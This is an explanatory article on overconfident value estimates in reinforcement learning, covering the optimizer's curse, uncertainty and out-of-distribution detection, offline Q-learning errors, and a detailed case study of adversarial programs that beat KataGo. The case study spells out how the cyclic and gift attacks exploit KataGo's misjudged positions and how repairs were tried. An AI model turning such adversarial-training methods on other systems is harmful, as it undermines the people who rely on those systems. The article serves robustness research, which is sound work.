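# Overconfident value estimates under distribution shift in reinforcement learning agents

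## Value estimates, unfamiliar inputs and what counts as overconfidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program usually chooses among its options using a learned estimate of how good a situation, an action or an answer is. Because the estimate comes from limited data, it can be far too high where data are sparse, and a program that seeks the highest estimate tends to choose these overestimated options. Researchers have found such errors in board games, simulated robots and language models, and have proposed many ways to detect them, with mixed success.

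### Agents, rewards and values

The learning program is the *agent*. At each step it observes a *state* (the position on a board, say, or the readings of a robot's sensors), takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions. Training aims at a high total of rewards over time, called the return, in which later rewards usually count for less:

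G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns the most reward immediately, but a drone with a low battery collects more over the whole mission if it leaves to recharge.

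An agent choosing an action doesn't know its future rewards, so it has to predict them. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. In a game that pays 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, without discounting, V is the probability of winning. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A *value estimate* is a network's prediction of V or Q. If each minute of driving counts as a reward of −1, a navigation app's estimate of the remaining drive home is like an estimate of V, and its estimate for the same drive if the driver takes the next exit is like an estimate of Q.

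Some tasks have no usable reward. For example, nobody has a formula for the quality of a chatbot's answer. Developers then collect judgements from people or another AI system and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs in place of a true reward. A restaurant could similarly train a program on diners' past ratings to predict how they would rate a dish that no one has ordered yet. A reward model typically scores an output that already exists, whereas V and Q predict future reward. Both kinds of score are learned, and some other process then tries to maximize them.

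### How an agent leaves its training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model saw in training and those it meets in use. A state, action or answer that the training data cover poorly or not at all is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the effect with a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. The model's prediction follows the curve closely inside that interval but drifts away from it outside, where there are no training data to constrain it. Training sets can also have gaps within the range they cover. A collection of cat and dog photographs may lack certain breeds, for example, so an OOD input need not look extreme or strange to a person.

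Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes shifts in the inputs from shifts in the labels or in what the labels mean. Overconfident value estimates mostly involve shifted inputs. The environment's rules, such as the rules of Go or the laws of motion, stay the same, but the agent reaches unfamiliar states.

An opponent may steer an agent into unfamiliar states, as happened to KataGo, a very strong Go program that rated its chances at 99% in games it was losing. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, with no new interaction to correct its mistakes. The learned policy departs from the behaviour in the dataset and so depends on value estimates for actions that nobody tried. When developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, its answers drift away from those the raters judged. In these last two cases, the optimization itself leads to unfamiliar inputs,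 without an adversary.

### Two meanings of "overconfident"

A Go program that puts its chance of winning at 0.99 has stated a confidence, and anyone with enough games can check it. The check is called *calibration*: gather the positions in which the program said 0.99 and count how many it went on to win. A calibrated program wins about 99 in 100 of them. Valdenegro-Toro defines overconfidence in this sense as a stated confidence above the observed frequency of being right. The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin and weights it by the number nᵢ of predictions there:

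ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, so a program can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about one type of position. Suppose that one in a thousand of the positions the program values at 0.99 is of a type it always loses, and that it wins 99% of the rest. Its overall record on these positions falls only to 98.9%, which few people would notice, but an opponent who knows how to reach that type of position still wins every time. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a model which always gives its own average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence gives no clue about any single case.

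Calibration on familiar data also does not carry over to unfamiliar data. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues that corrupted the test inputs at five increasing levels of severity. Calibration error increased with severity for several uncertainty methods, and it increased least for ensembles (groups of networks trained for the same task).

A Q-value of 340 for "turn left" does not include a probability of being right, and neither does a reward model's score of 7.2 for an answer. Calibration does not apply to these numbers because there is no stated probability to compare with observed frequencies, but one can test whether they are too high. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested this on DQN, a network that learns Q-values for Atari video games. They averaged its value estimates during training,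 then ran the finished policy to measure the discounted return it collected. The estimates were consistently higher than the true returns, in some games vastly so.

An estimate above the true value is an *overestimation*. It is also overconfident if nothing in the model's output indicates the error. With Q-values and reward scores, the fault is in the algorithm, which ranks the options as though every number were equally reliable. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty" and contrast it with deliberate optimism, where an agent adds a bonus to uncertain actions in order to learn about them.

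### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent has ten actions, each truly worth 0, and its value estimates contain independent random errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. That estimate is below 0 only if all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The highest estimate averages about 1.54, so the agent overestimates the value of its chosen action by that amount on average.

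Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which deals with business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for the expected disappointment, which is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four, and keeps rising more and more slowly as options are added. He also gives a short proof that does not assume normal errors. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as B's. If the estimates are unbiased, B's error is zero on average, so A's is zero or more on average.

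The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment drops from 0.85 to 0.22, and at three standard deviations it practically vanishes. Shared errors also reduce it. If all estimates rise and fall together, the maximum is no more biased than any single estimate. But the bias can occur even when errors aren't independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if m equally good actions have errors that sum to zero across the actions and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For ten actions and C = 1, the excess is at least one third.

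Overestimating every action equally would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. But errors are larger where data are thin, so picking the action with the highest estimate tends to favor unfamiliar actions. Suppose the estimates of nine familiar actions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of one unfamiliar action has an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all ten actions are again truly worth 0. The agent picks the unfamiliar action about 47% of the time, and when it does, the estimate is on average about 1.7 too high.

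An agent can overestimate values even when its data contain no random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to the exact values at a handful of states. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but made larger errors at the states in between, so the maximum over ten actions was further from the true value than with a less flexible one. Neural networks are also very flexible, so they may make similar errors.

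The same bias has a long history outside reinforcement learning. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) traces its rediscovery in economics and decision analysis and relates it to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. In Q-learning the bias recurs, because the training target for an action is the reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how an overestimate in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. The standard countermeasure, Double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to select the action and another to evaluate it, which works to the extent that the two sets have different errors.

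Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, so that a surprisingly high estimate counts for less. Ben-Haim makes the practical objection that someone has to supply the probabilities. *Pessimism* in reinforcement learning is similar to Smith and Winkler's approach. It lowers an estimate where data are thin or uncertainty is high, so that the agent avoids such choices. This requires a measure of uncertainty.

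### Estimating what the model does not know

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the world. A backgammon player can become more certain about an unusual opening by playing more games that start that way, but can't learn to predict the dice. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates that an estimate rests on too little evidence. An agent that avoided both kinds would also turn down well-understood gambles with good odds.

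The most common measure of epistemic uncertainty is disagreement within an *ensemble*. Developers start several networks, often about five, from different random weights and train them on the same task and data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and may diverge elsewhere, so the variance of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. If each member predicts a whole distribution of returns, the ensemble can also separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) takes the variance between members as epistemic and the spread of their averaged distribution as aleatoric. But members can agree and still be wrong. In a small curve-fitting test in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), the disagreement of a ten-member ensemble collapsed in the gaps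 between clusters of training points, where it should have been high.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar signal from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. If it stays on afterwards, repeated runs on the same input give different outputs, and their variance is used in place of ensemble disagreement. *When to ASK* (2026) uses this method to decide when a reinforcement learning agent should ask a language model for help.

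*Random network distillation* measures novelty by training one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and frozen. The first network learns only from the training data and tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the size of the mismatch between the two outputs serves as the novelty score. This score does not involve the agent's values, but *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) connects it to ensemble disagreement.

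*Density scores* measure how common an input is, often by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to a network's internal features and flagging inputs that fall in sparse regions. *Reconstruction scores* measure the error when a network compresses an input and rebuilds it. The network is trained on normal inputs, so it rebuilds abnormal ones badly. According to *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), reconstruction methods can be simple and easy to interpret but struggle with noisy, high-dimensional data and with patterns over time.

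*Learned error predictors* estimate directly whether a model's output is wrong. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes extra modules that do this by reading the trained model's internal activations. Such a module needs examples of past errors to learn from. Because it is also a trained network, it can be wrong on new inputs too.

### Unusual, wrong, or worth acting on

A warning signal can be good in different senses, and experiments often measure only one of them.

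One test is whether the signal picks out unusual inputs. The standard score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC summarizes performance over all possible alarm thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms occur at any one threshold. If 10 states in 10,000 are anomalous, a detector that catches nine of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal states produces about 500 false alarms and nine true ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also measuring the area under the precision-recall curve for such imbalanced cases.

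Even detecting that an input is unfamiliar is difficult. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A density score on the classifier's features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on such classifiers are fundamentally misconceived, and that ensembles do not fix them. Their experiments used image classifiers, but the reasoning also applies to value networks, because training does not push a value network to represent details that never affected reward in its training data.

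Whether a state is unfamiliar and whether its value estimate is wrong are separate questions, because a value network may generalize correctly to a state it has never seen and may err in a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that appears in the training images but that the model failed to learn. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect out-of-distribution inputs were comparatively poor at detecting errors. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested both kinds of detection on the same value functions, in a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart. They used AUROC to measure whether uncertainty was high in states that the policy rarely visits, and correlation to measure whether it rose with the actual error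 in the value estimate.

A warning is useful only if the agent does better by acting on it. The agent can lower its value estimate, ask for help, hand over control or stop. Even a correct warning is of little use if every available action is equally unfamiliar, or if the helper knows no more than the agent does. A crude warning can still help by keeping the agent close to its data. The right response also depends on the setting. Diaz-Bone and colleagues *add* uncertainty to the value estimate because their agent can try the unfamiliar action and learn from the result. A pessimistic offline agent can't do this, so it subtracts the uncertainty. To find out whether a correction helps, experimenters have to run agents with and without it and compare the true rewards they collect.

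## KataGo's 99% confidence in lost Go positions

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019 and has kept improving. It plays far better than any human, and enthusiasts and professionals use it to analyse their games. It estimates its probability of winning from each position. Since 2022, researchers have trained several much weaker programs that beat KataGo by steering it into lost positions where its estimate stays above 99%.

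### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. Whoever fills a group's last liberty captures and removes the group. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player with the larger total of stones and surrounded empty points wins, after White gets a few extra points for moving second. Players call a group still on the board "dead" if it can no longer escape capture.

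KataGo's neural network takes in a position and has several *heads*, final parts of the network that each produce a separate output. The *policy head* gives every legal move a probability, which is high for promising moves. The *value head* estimates V, here the probability of winning. KataGo trains both heads on games against itself. The value head learns to predict who won each game, and the policy head learns to predict which moves a longer search rated highly.

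That search, *Monte Carlo tree search*, explores possible continuations and adds them to a growing tree, one position at a time. Each time, it starts from the current board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. At KataGo's own turns it follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here p is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has visited the move, and α is a constant. The average value is the mean of the value head's estimates over all positions explored after that move. The other term is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses a mirrored formula to pick the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the search reaches a new position, the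 value head evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. After a set number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

A longer search usually gives a better estimate, because positions further down the tree are closer to the end of the game. But the search averages estimates from the same value head, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game. Suppose the search has explored 100 positions after a move, and the value head gives 0.99 for 99 of them and 0.01 for the one where the opponent has just captured a large group. The average is still 0.98. It falls only if the search keeps returning to the capture, which requires enough visits and a policy head that gives the opponent's moves a fair probability.

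### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat one frozen copy of KataGo, the *victim*. They could run the victim's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The adversary's network was much smaller and started from random weights. It learned from games against the victim, whereas KataGo learns from games against itself. The adversary's tree search differed from KataGo's mainly in using the victim's policy head to predict the victim's replies. This let it find moves that are bad against a good player but work against the victim.

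An adversary that starts by playing randomly loses every game to a superhuman program and learns little. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and finally to the strongest version with more and more search.

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It takes one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, where KataGo could easily capture them. Human players would agree to remove such stones before counting. Under the computer rules used in these games, the stones stay on the board, and the empty areas around them don't count for KataGo. KataGo passes too early, the adversary passes as well, and the game ends with the adversary ahead. KataGo had trained under these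 rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play, so confusion over the rules does not explain the losses.

Wang and colleagues then blocked the victim from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. Letting the victim search with 32 visits was also enough to defeat the adversary.

So they trained a second adversary against the patched victim, this time with 14% of KataGo's training computation. It learned what they call the *cyclic attack*. The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and the victim surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from the outside, while the victim, far ahead on points, often plays elsewhere. Eventually the ring runs out of liberties and the adversary captures all of it, which is usually enough to win.

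A Go expert on the team analysed one such game. The victim's estimate passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began to build its bait on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, the victim could still have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with only a few months of experience might have found.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With the ban on early passing in force, it won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 at ten million. With only 50 games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. A search of that size takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer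 hardware, while the adversary used only 600 visits.

The adversary is a poor player in general. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at novice level, and a novice on the research team beat it. It wins against KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness in the program. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

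Other Go programs have the same weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo.

### An estimate above 99% until the capture

Wang and colleagues recorded the win probability from KataGo's value head after its last move in 250 games that it played without search against the passing attack. The estimate was above 99.5% every time, but KataGo won only three of the games (1.2%). KataGo also predicts the final score, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

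The adversary's value head, which had trained on this kind of game, gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning, and it won 98.8% of games. Its score predictions were typically off by about two points, while the victim's were off by more than 200. So a smaller network of the same general type can evaluate these positions almost perfectly if it has seen enough of them, but KataGo's training games did not include them.

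In the cyclic attack, the error lasts longer and search does not correct it. The victim's estimated win probability is typically above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured the error over whole games with the *cross-entropy loss*, which is also what KataGo's training minimizes for the value head. For one forecast it is

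loss = −ln(probability given to the actual result)

in units called nats. A forecast of 0.99 costs 0.01 nats if the program wins and 4.6 if it loses. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69 either way. A program that always answered 0.99 and lost 97.3% of its games would average about 4.5 nats per forecast, more than six times the cost of admitting ignorance with a coin flip.

The researchers plotted this loss move by move for KataGo at 4,096 visits and compared it with KataGo's games against itself. In games that the adversary won, the loss stayed well above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only in the last 40 to 50 moves. Play often continues long after the ring is lost, so these last moves probably include many where KataGo's position was already obviously lost.

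An ordinary calibration check would miss all of this, because rings are very uncommon in normal games.

### Why the network overrates rings

Wu has suggested that KataGo's overconfidence comes from how its network counts liberties. The network was convolutional, which means that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty has to pass along the group over many layers. If the group forms a ring, that information can travel all the way round and return to where it started, and the network has no way to mark the liberty as already counted. It may then count the same liberties several times and rate a nearly captured group as very safe.

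Training gave KataGo little chance to correct this. Rings seldom form in self-play, and both players use the same value head. If it rates a ring as safe, neither player has much reason to attack or defend it, so the ring tends to survive and the game's result seems to confirm the estimate. This feedback is an inference from how self-play works. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that playing only against an equal that reasons in the same way may leave a program stuck with a bad way of judging groups.

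Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They made pairs of nearly identical boards, changing or moving one or two stones to break the ring in one of them. This barely affected the score and did not change the best next move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's *activations*, the numbers that its units produce for a given input. The strongest version had 40 main layers of 256 channels each, with one activation per channel for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the position with the ring and the one with the broken ring. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on such positions when both were given the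 intact ring. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared two boards whose rings were both broken.

This evidence links the channels to rings fairly convincingly, but it doesn't prove that the error starts in those channels. The retrained network began to differ from the original some layers earlier, most clearly from about layer 21, and the tests covered only a handful of positions. Wang and colleagues propose intervening on the channels directly to test whether this corrects the estimate.

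### Three repairs and the attacks that followed

Wu tried the most direct repair first. Starting in December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from ring positions taken from the adversary's games. He added pairs of positions in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn to distinguish them. The share of such games later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

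The defense worked against the original attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against the new network without search, and none of 400 with search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo. They trained one adversary against the December 2023 network, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also found the *gift attack*, which does not involve rings of stones, by starting from an early, non-cyclic version of Wang and colleagues' adversary.

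The gift attack uses the *superko* rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. The victim lets the adversary capture two stones and needs to capture one back. But superko forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The sacrifice would gain the victim nothing even without the rule. The network's input marks the moves that superko forbids, so missing information cannot explain the mistake.

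In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May the ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, more oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its last round of training took under 1% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked, although it built on earlier adversaries.

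For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues automated this exchange. They started from the 2022 network, trained it against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this nine times. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Each new victim soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits.

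The ninth adversary nevertheless won 59% of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. Two new adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made the program harder to attack when it searches deeply. They also made it slightly weaker at ordinary Go, since the 2022 network won 66% of games against it.

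All nine adversaries built rings, varying the ring's size, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside it. A human who knows how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all by capturing the small inside group before the ring is captured. The victims seem to have learned particular kinds of ring rather than a general rule for counting liberties. Training the nine adversaries took about 5,100 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with about 280 for the nine victims. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a way to generate many different attacks with less computation might make this repair work.

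Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's explanation with the third repair. They replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches and can combine information from any two patches in a single layer. They trained it from scratch through self-play. It reached roughly the level of the top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

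The transformer-based program had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error, and self-play training is a likelier cause. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not appear to shrink as the program improved. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better, but theirs failed even on small boards, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

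| Program attacked | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
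| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is now moving to transformers. According to its training website, the software gained support for them in July 2026, and the public training run began switching its self-play games to transformer networks on August 25. There seems to be no published attack on these networks yet, although someone may have tried one informally. The earlier transformer result does not establish how well they would resist attack, because Tseng and colleagues' network had far less training than KataGo's main networks and never trained on the special starting positions that Wu had collected. Tseng and colleagues also mention a study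 in which a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers was more robust to a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

### What could have warned the program

A user who doubts KataGo's estimate can let it search longer. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten games that KataGo had lost to the adversary at 1,600 visits. Their expert picked the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and they repeated the search with larger budgets. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten positions at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000. Testing fixed positions rules out other ways a longer search might help in full games, such as by making KataGo's replies harder for the adversary to predict.

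Tseng and colleagues give an example in which the estimate changes with more search. On an 11-by-11 board with a ring, Black was winning, but their transformer gave White a 79.9% chance at 512 visits. With one stone swapped to break the ring, it correctly gave White 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, it was also correct about the ring position, giving White 6.5%. A program could treat such a large gap between a short and a long search as a warning, even when it is unclear which estimate is right.

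An adversary can learn to create positions where this check fails because the longer and shorter searches are both wrong. The ten positions came from an early adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary trained against up to 131,072, and its traps take longer to close. In samples of 25 games each, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the victim's last chance, up from 6.4 for the early adversary. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, and searched each with a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

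The gift attack is easier to detect by searching than the cyclic attack, because it plays out within a small, fixed number of moves. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once the victim uses more than about 1,000 visits. In a cyclic attack, the victim can make the decisive mistake almost any number of moves before the capture.

Sudden swings in the win estimate are another possible alarm, but it would usually come too late. In some lost games, the victim's estimate jumped up and down several times before settling on a loss, while the adversary's estimate changed slowly. The victim's last chance to save the game came six to eight moves before the capture on average, but its estimate often fell only one move before the capture. Big swings also occur in normal games when a player makes a serious mistake, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often they would cause false alarms.

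KataGo also has a learned error predictor of the kind described earlier. The network predicts the short-term error of its own value estimate, and the search gives less weight to positions where the predicted error is large, as Wu explains in *Other Methods Implemented in KataGo*, part of KataGo's documentation. The victims' settings in Tseng and colleagues' experiments include an option called "useUncertainty", which probably refers to this feature. If so, the feature was running during the losses and did not prevent them.

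The predictor plausibly shares the value head's blind spot, though this is an inference. It learns from the same self-play games, where rings are rare and seldom lead to a surprise. It is also trained to predict only how much the evaluation is likely to change over the next moves. In a cyclic attack the estimate can stay near 0.99 for a hundred moves, so for most of that time a low predicted error would be correct in this narrow sense. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report what error the network predicted in the lost games, and logging it would be a simple test of this inference.

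Comparing several value networks would help only if they did not all make the same mistake, and in Go even separately developed programs misjudge rings of stones.

Another possible warning sign is unusual activity inside the network, which can be measured without using the value estimate. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), an earlier project on simulated humanoid robots that compete in pairs, for example with one trying to run past the other. Their adversaries often won without doing anything that looked like skilled play. The researchers fitted a density model to the victim's activations in games against normal opponents and found that its activations against an adversary were much less probable under that model. The attack had put the victim's network into a state that normal games rarely produce, which was detectable from its activations even though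 its behaviour did not adapt.

Their aim was to understand the attacks, so the result doesn't show how well an alarm based on it would work during play. In Go, the layer-26 channels are encouraging because they respond to the ring even while the value estimate stays high. But Wang and colleagues found those channels by comparing ring positions with near copies, which required knowing that rings were the problem. A general detector would have to notice two or three unusual channels out of 256 in one layer without knowing this. It would also have to avoid false alarms in ordinary games, where nearly every position is new to the program and its estimate is usually sound.

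## Q-learning from a fixed dataset

KataGo's worst errors appear when an opponent steers it into positions it misjudges. An agent that learns Q-values from a fixed dataset can run into its own errors without an opponent, because during training it repeatedly selects the action with the highest estimate. Developers use this offline learning when trial and error would be costly or dangerous, for example to learn driving from recordings of human drivers. In early experiments with neural networks, agents trained this way often did far worse than the agent that had collected the data, while their value estimates grew out of control.

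### How one update spreads an error

The dataset is a long list of *transitions*. Each one records a state s, the action a that someone took there, the reward r and the next state s′. Q-learning goes through the list again and again, and each time moves its estimate Q(s, a) toward a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ possible in s′. The reward and the next state come from the dataset, but the values Q(s′, a′) come from the network being trained.

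Suppose a recorded driver braked before a bend and then steered gently through it. The target for braking depends on the best action in the bend, so the algorithm evaluates every action the car could take there, including accelerating. Nobody in the dataset accelerated in the bend, so the network's estimate for it is extrapolated from other situations. Taking the maximum tends to select extrapolations that are too high. If the best action is truly worth 10 and the network estimates accelerating at 14, then with γ = 0.99 the target for braking is 3.96 too high. Training moves the estimate for braking toward that target, so the error spreads to an action that is in the dataset. The target for whatever the driver did before braking then includes the inflated value, and the error moves back another step.

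A robot's actions, such as the forces at its joints, are often continuous, so no algorithm can check them all. *Actor-critic* methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output the action with the highest value estimate from the Q-network (the critic). This training also pushes the actor toward actions whose values the critic overestimates.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the resulting error *extrapolation error*. They trace it mainly to missing data, but name two other causes. If an action has random results, a few recorded outcomes may not be representative. Training also gives common transitions more weight, so the network may poorly fit the rare ones that its own policy would visit.

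They also give a small example in which the data contain only optimal play. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. Action b earns a reward of 1 in state 0, and every other choice earns 0. The best policy plays b in state 0, which leads to state 1, and then a, which leads back. The dataset contains only these two transitions. With γ = 0.99, the true value of b in state 0 is about 50.3, and that of a in state 1 is about 49.7. Because each action appears only once in the data, a learner may give it the same value in both states. The learner then rates b above a in state 1 too, and plays b forever, although b earns nothing there. If it also uses these extrapolated values in its targets, as Q-learning does, the target for b becomes 1 + 0.99 × Q(b). The estimate for b then settles at 100, about twice the true value in state 0.

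### How errors accumulate and why new data would stop them

Small errors can add up to large ones. Suppose that each maximum picks an estimate 0.5 too high, on top of any error that the estimate already contains. If the current bias is b, the next update makes it 0.99 × (b + 0.5). Starting from zero, the bias is about 0.5 after one update, 4.7 after ten and 31 after a hundred. It stops growing when it reproduces itself:

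b = 0.99 × (b + 0.5), so b = 0.99 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 49.5

The final bias is almost a hundred times the error each update adds. With γ = 0.9 the bias would be only 4.5, so the problem is worst in tasks where distant rewards matter.

This calculation assumes that the added error stays the same size. In a neural network, raising the value of one action also tends to raise the values of similar actions, including ones missing from the dataset. Suppose the most overrated unseen action always scores 2% above the recorded one. Each update then multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, so it grows without limit. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, call this a vicious loop and prove that training can diverge in this way.

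An online agent can correct an overestimate by acting on it. If it overrates accelerating in the bend, it will try accelerating, receive a bad reward and add that transition to its data, which will lower the estimate. The overestimate may even have been useful, because it made the agent explore. An offline agent can't collect new data, so it may never see what accelerating leads to, however many updates it makes. However, according to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, overestimates can also make the weights of an online agent's network explode until it loses its ability to learn.

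Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes the maximum over estimated action values, a bias that Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described in 1993. Double DQN, the neural-network version of Double Q-learning, reduced this bias in Atari games. It should help less with a fixed dataset, because neither of its two networks is trained on the outcomes of actions missing from the data.

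### Agents that did worse than their own data

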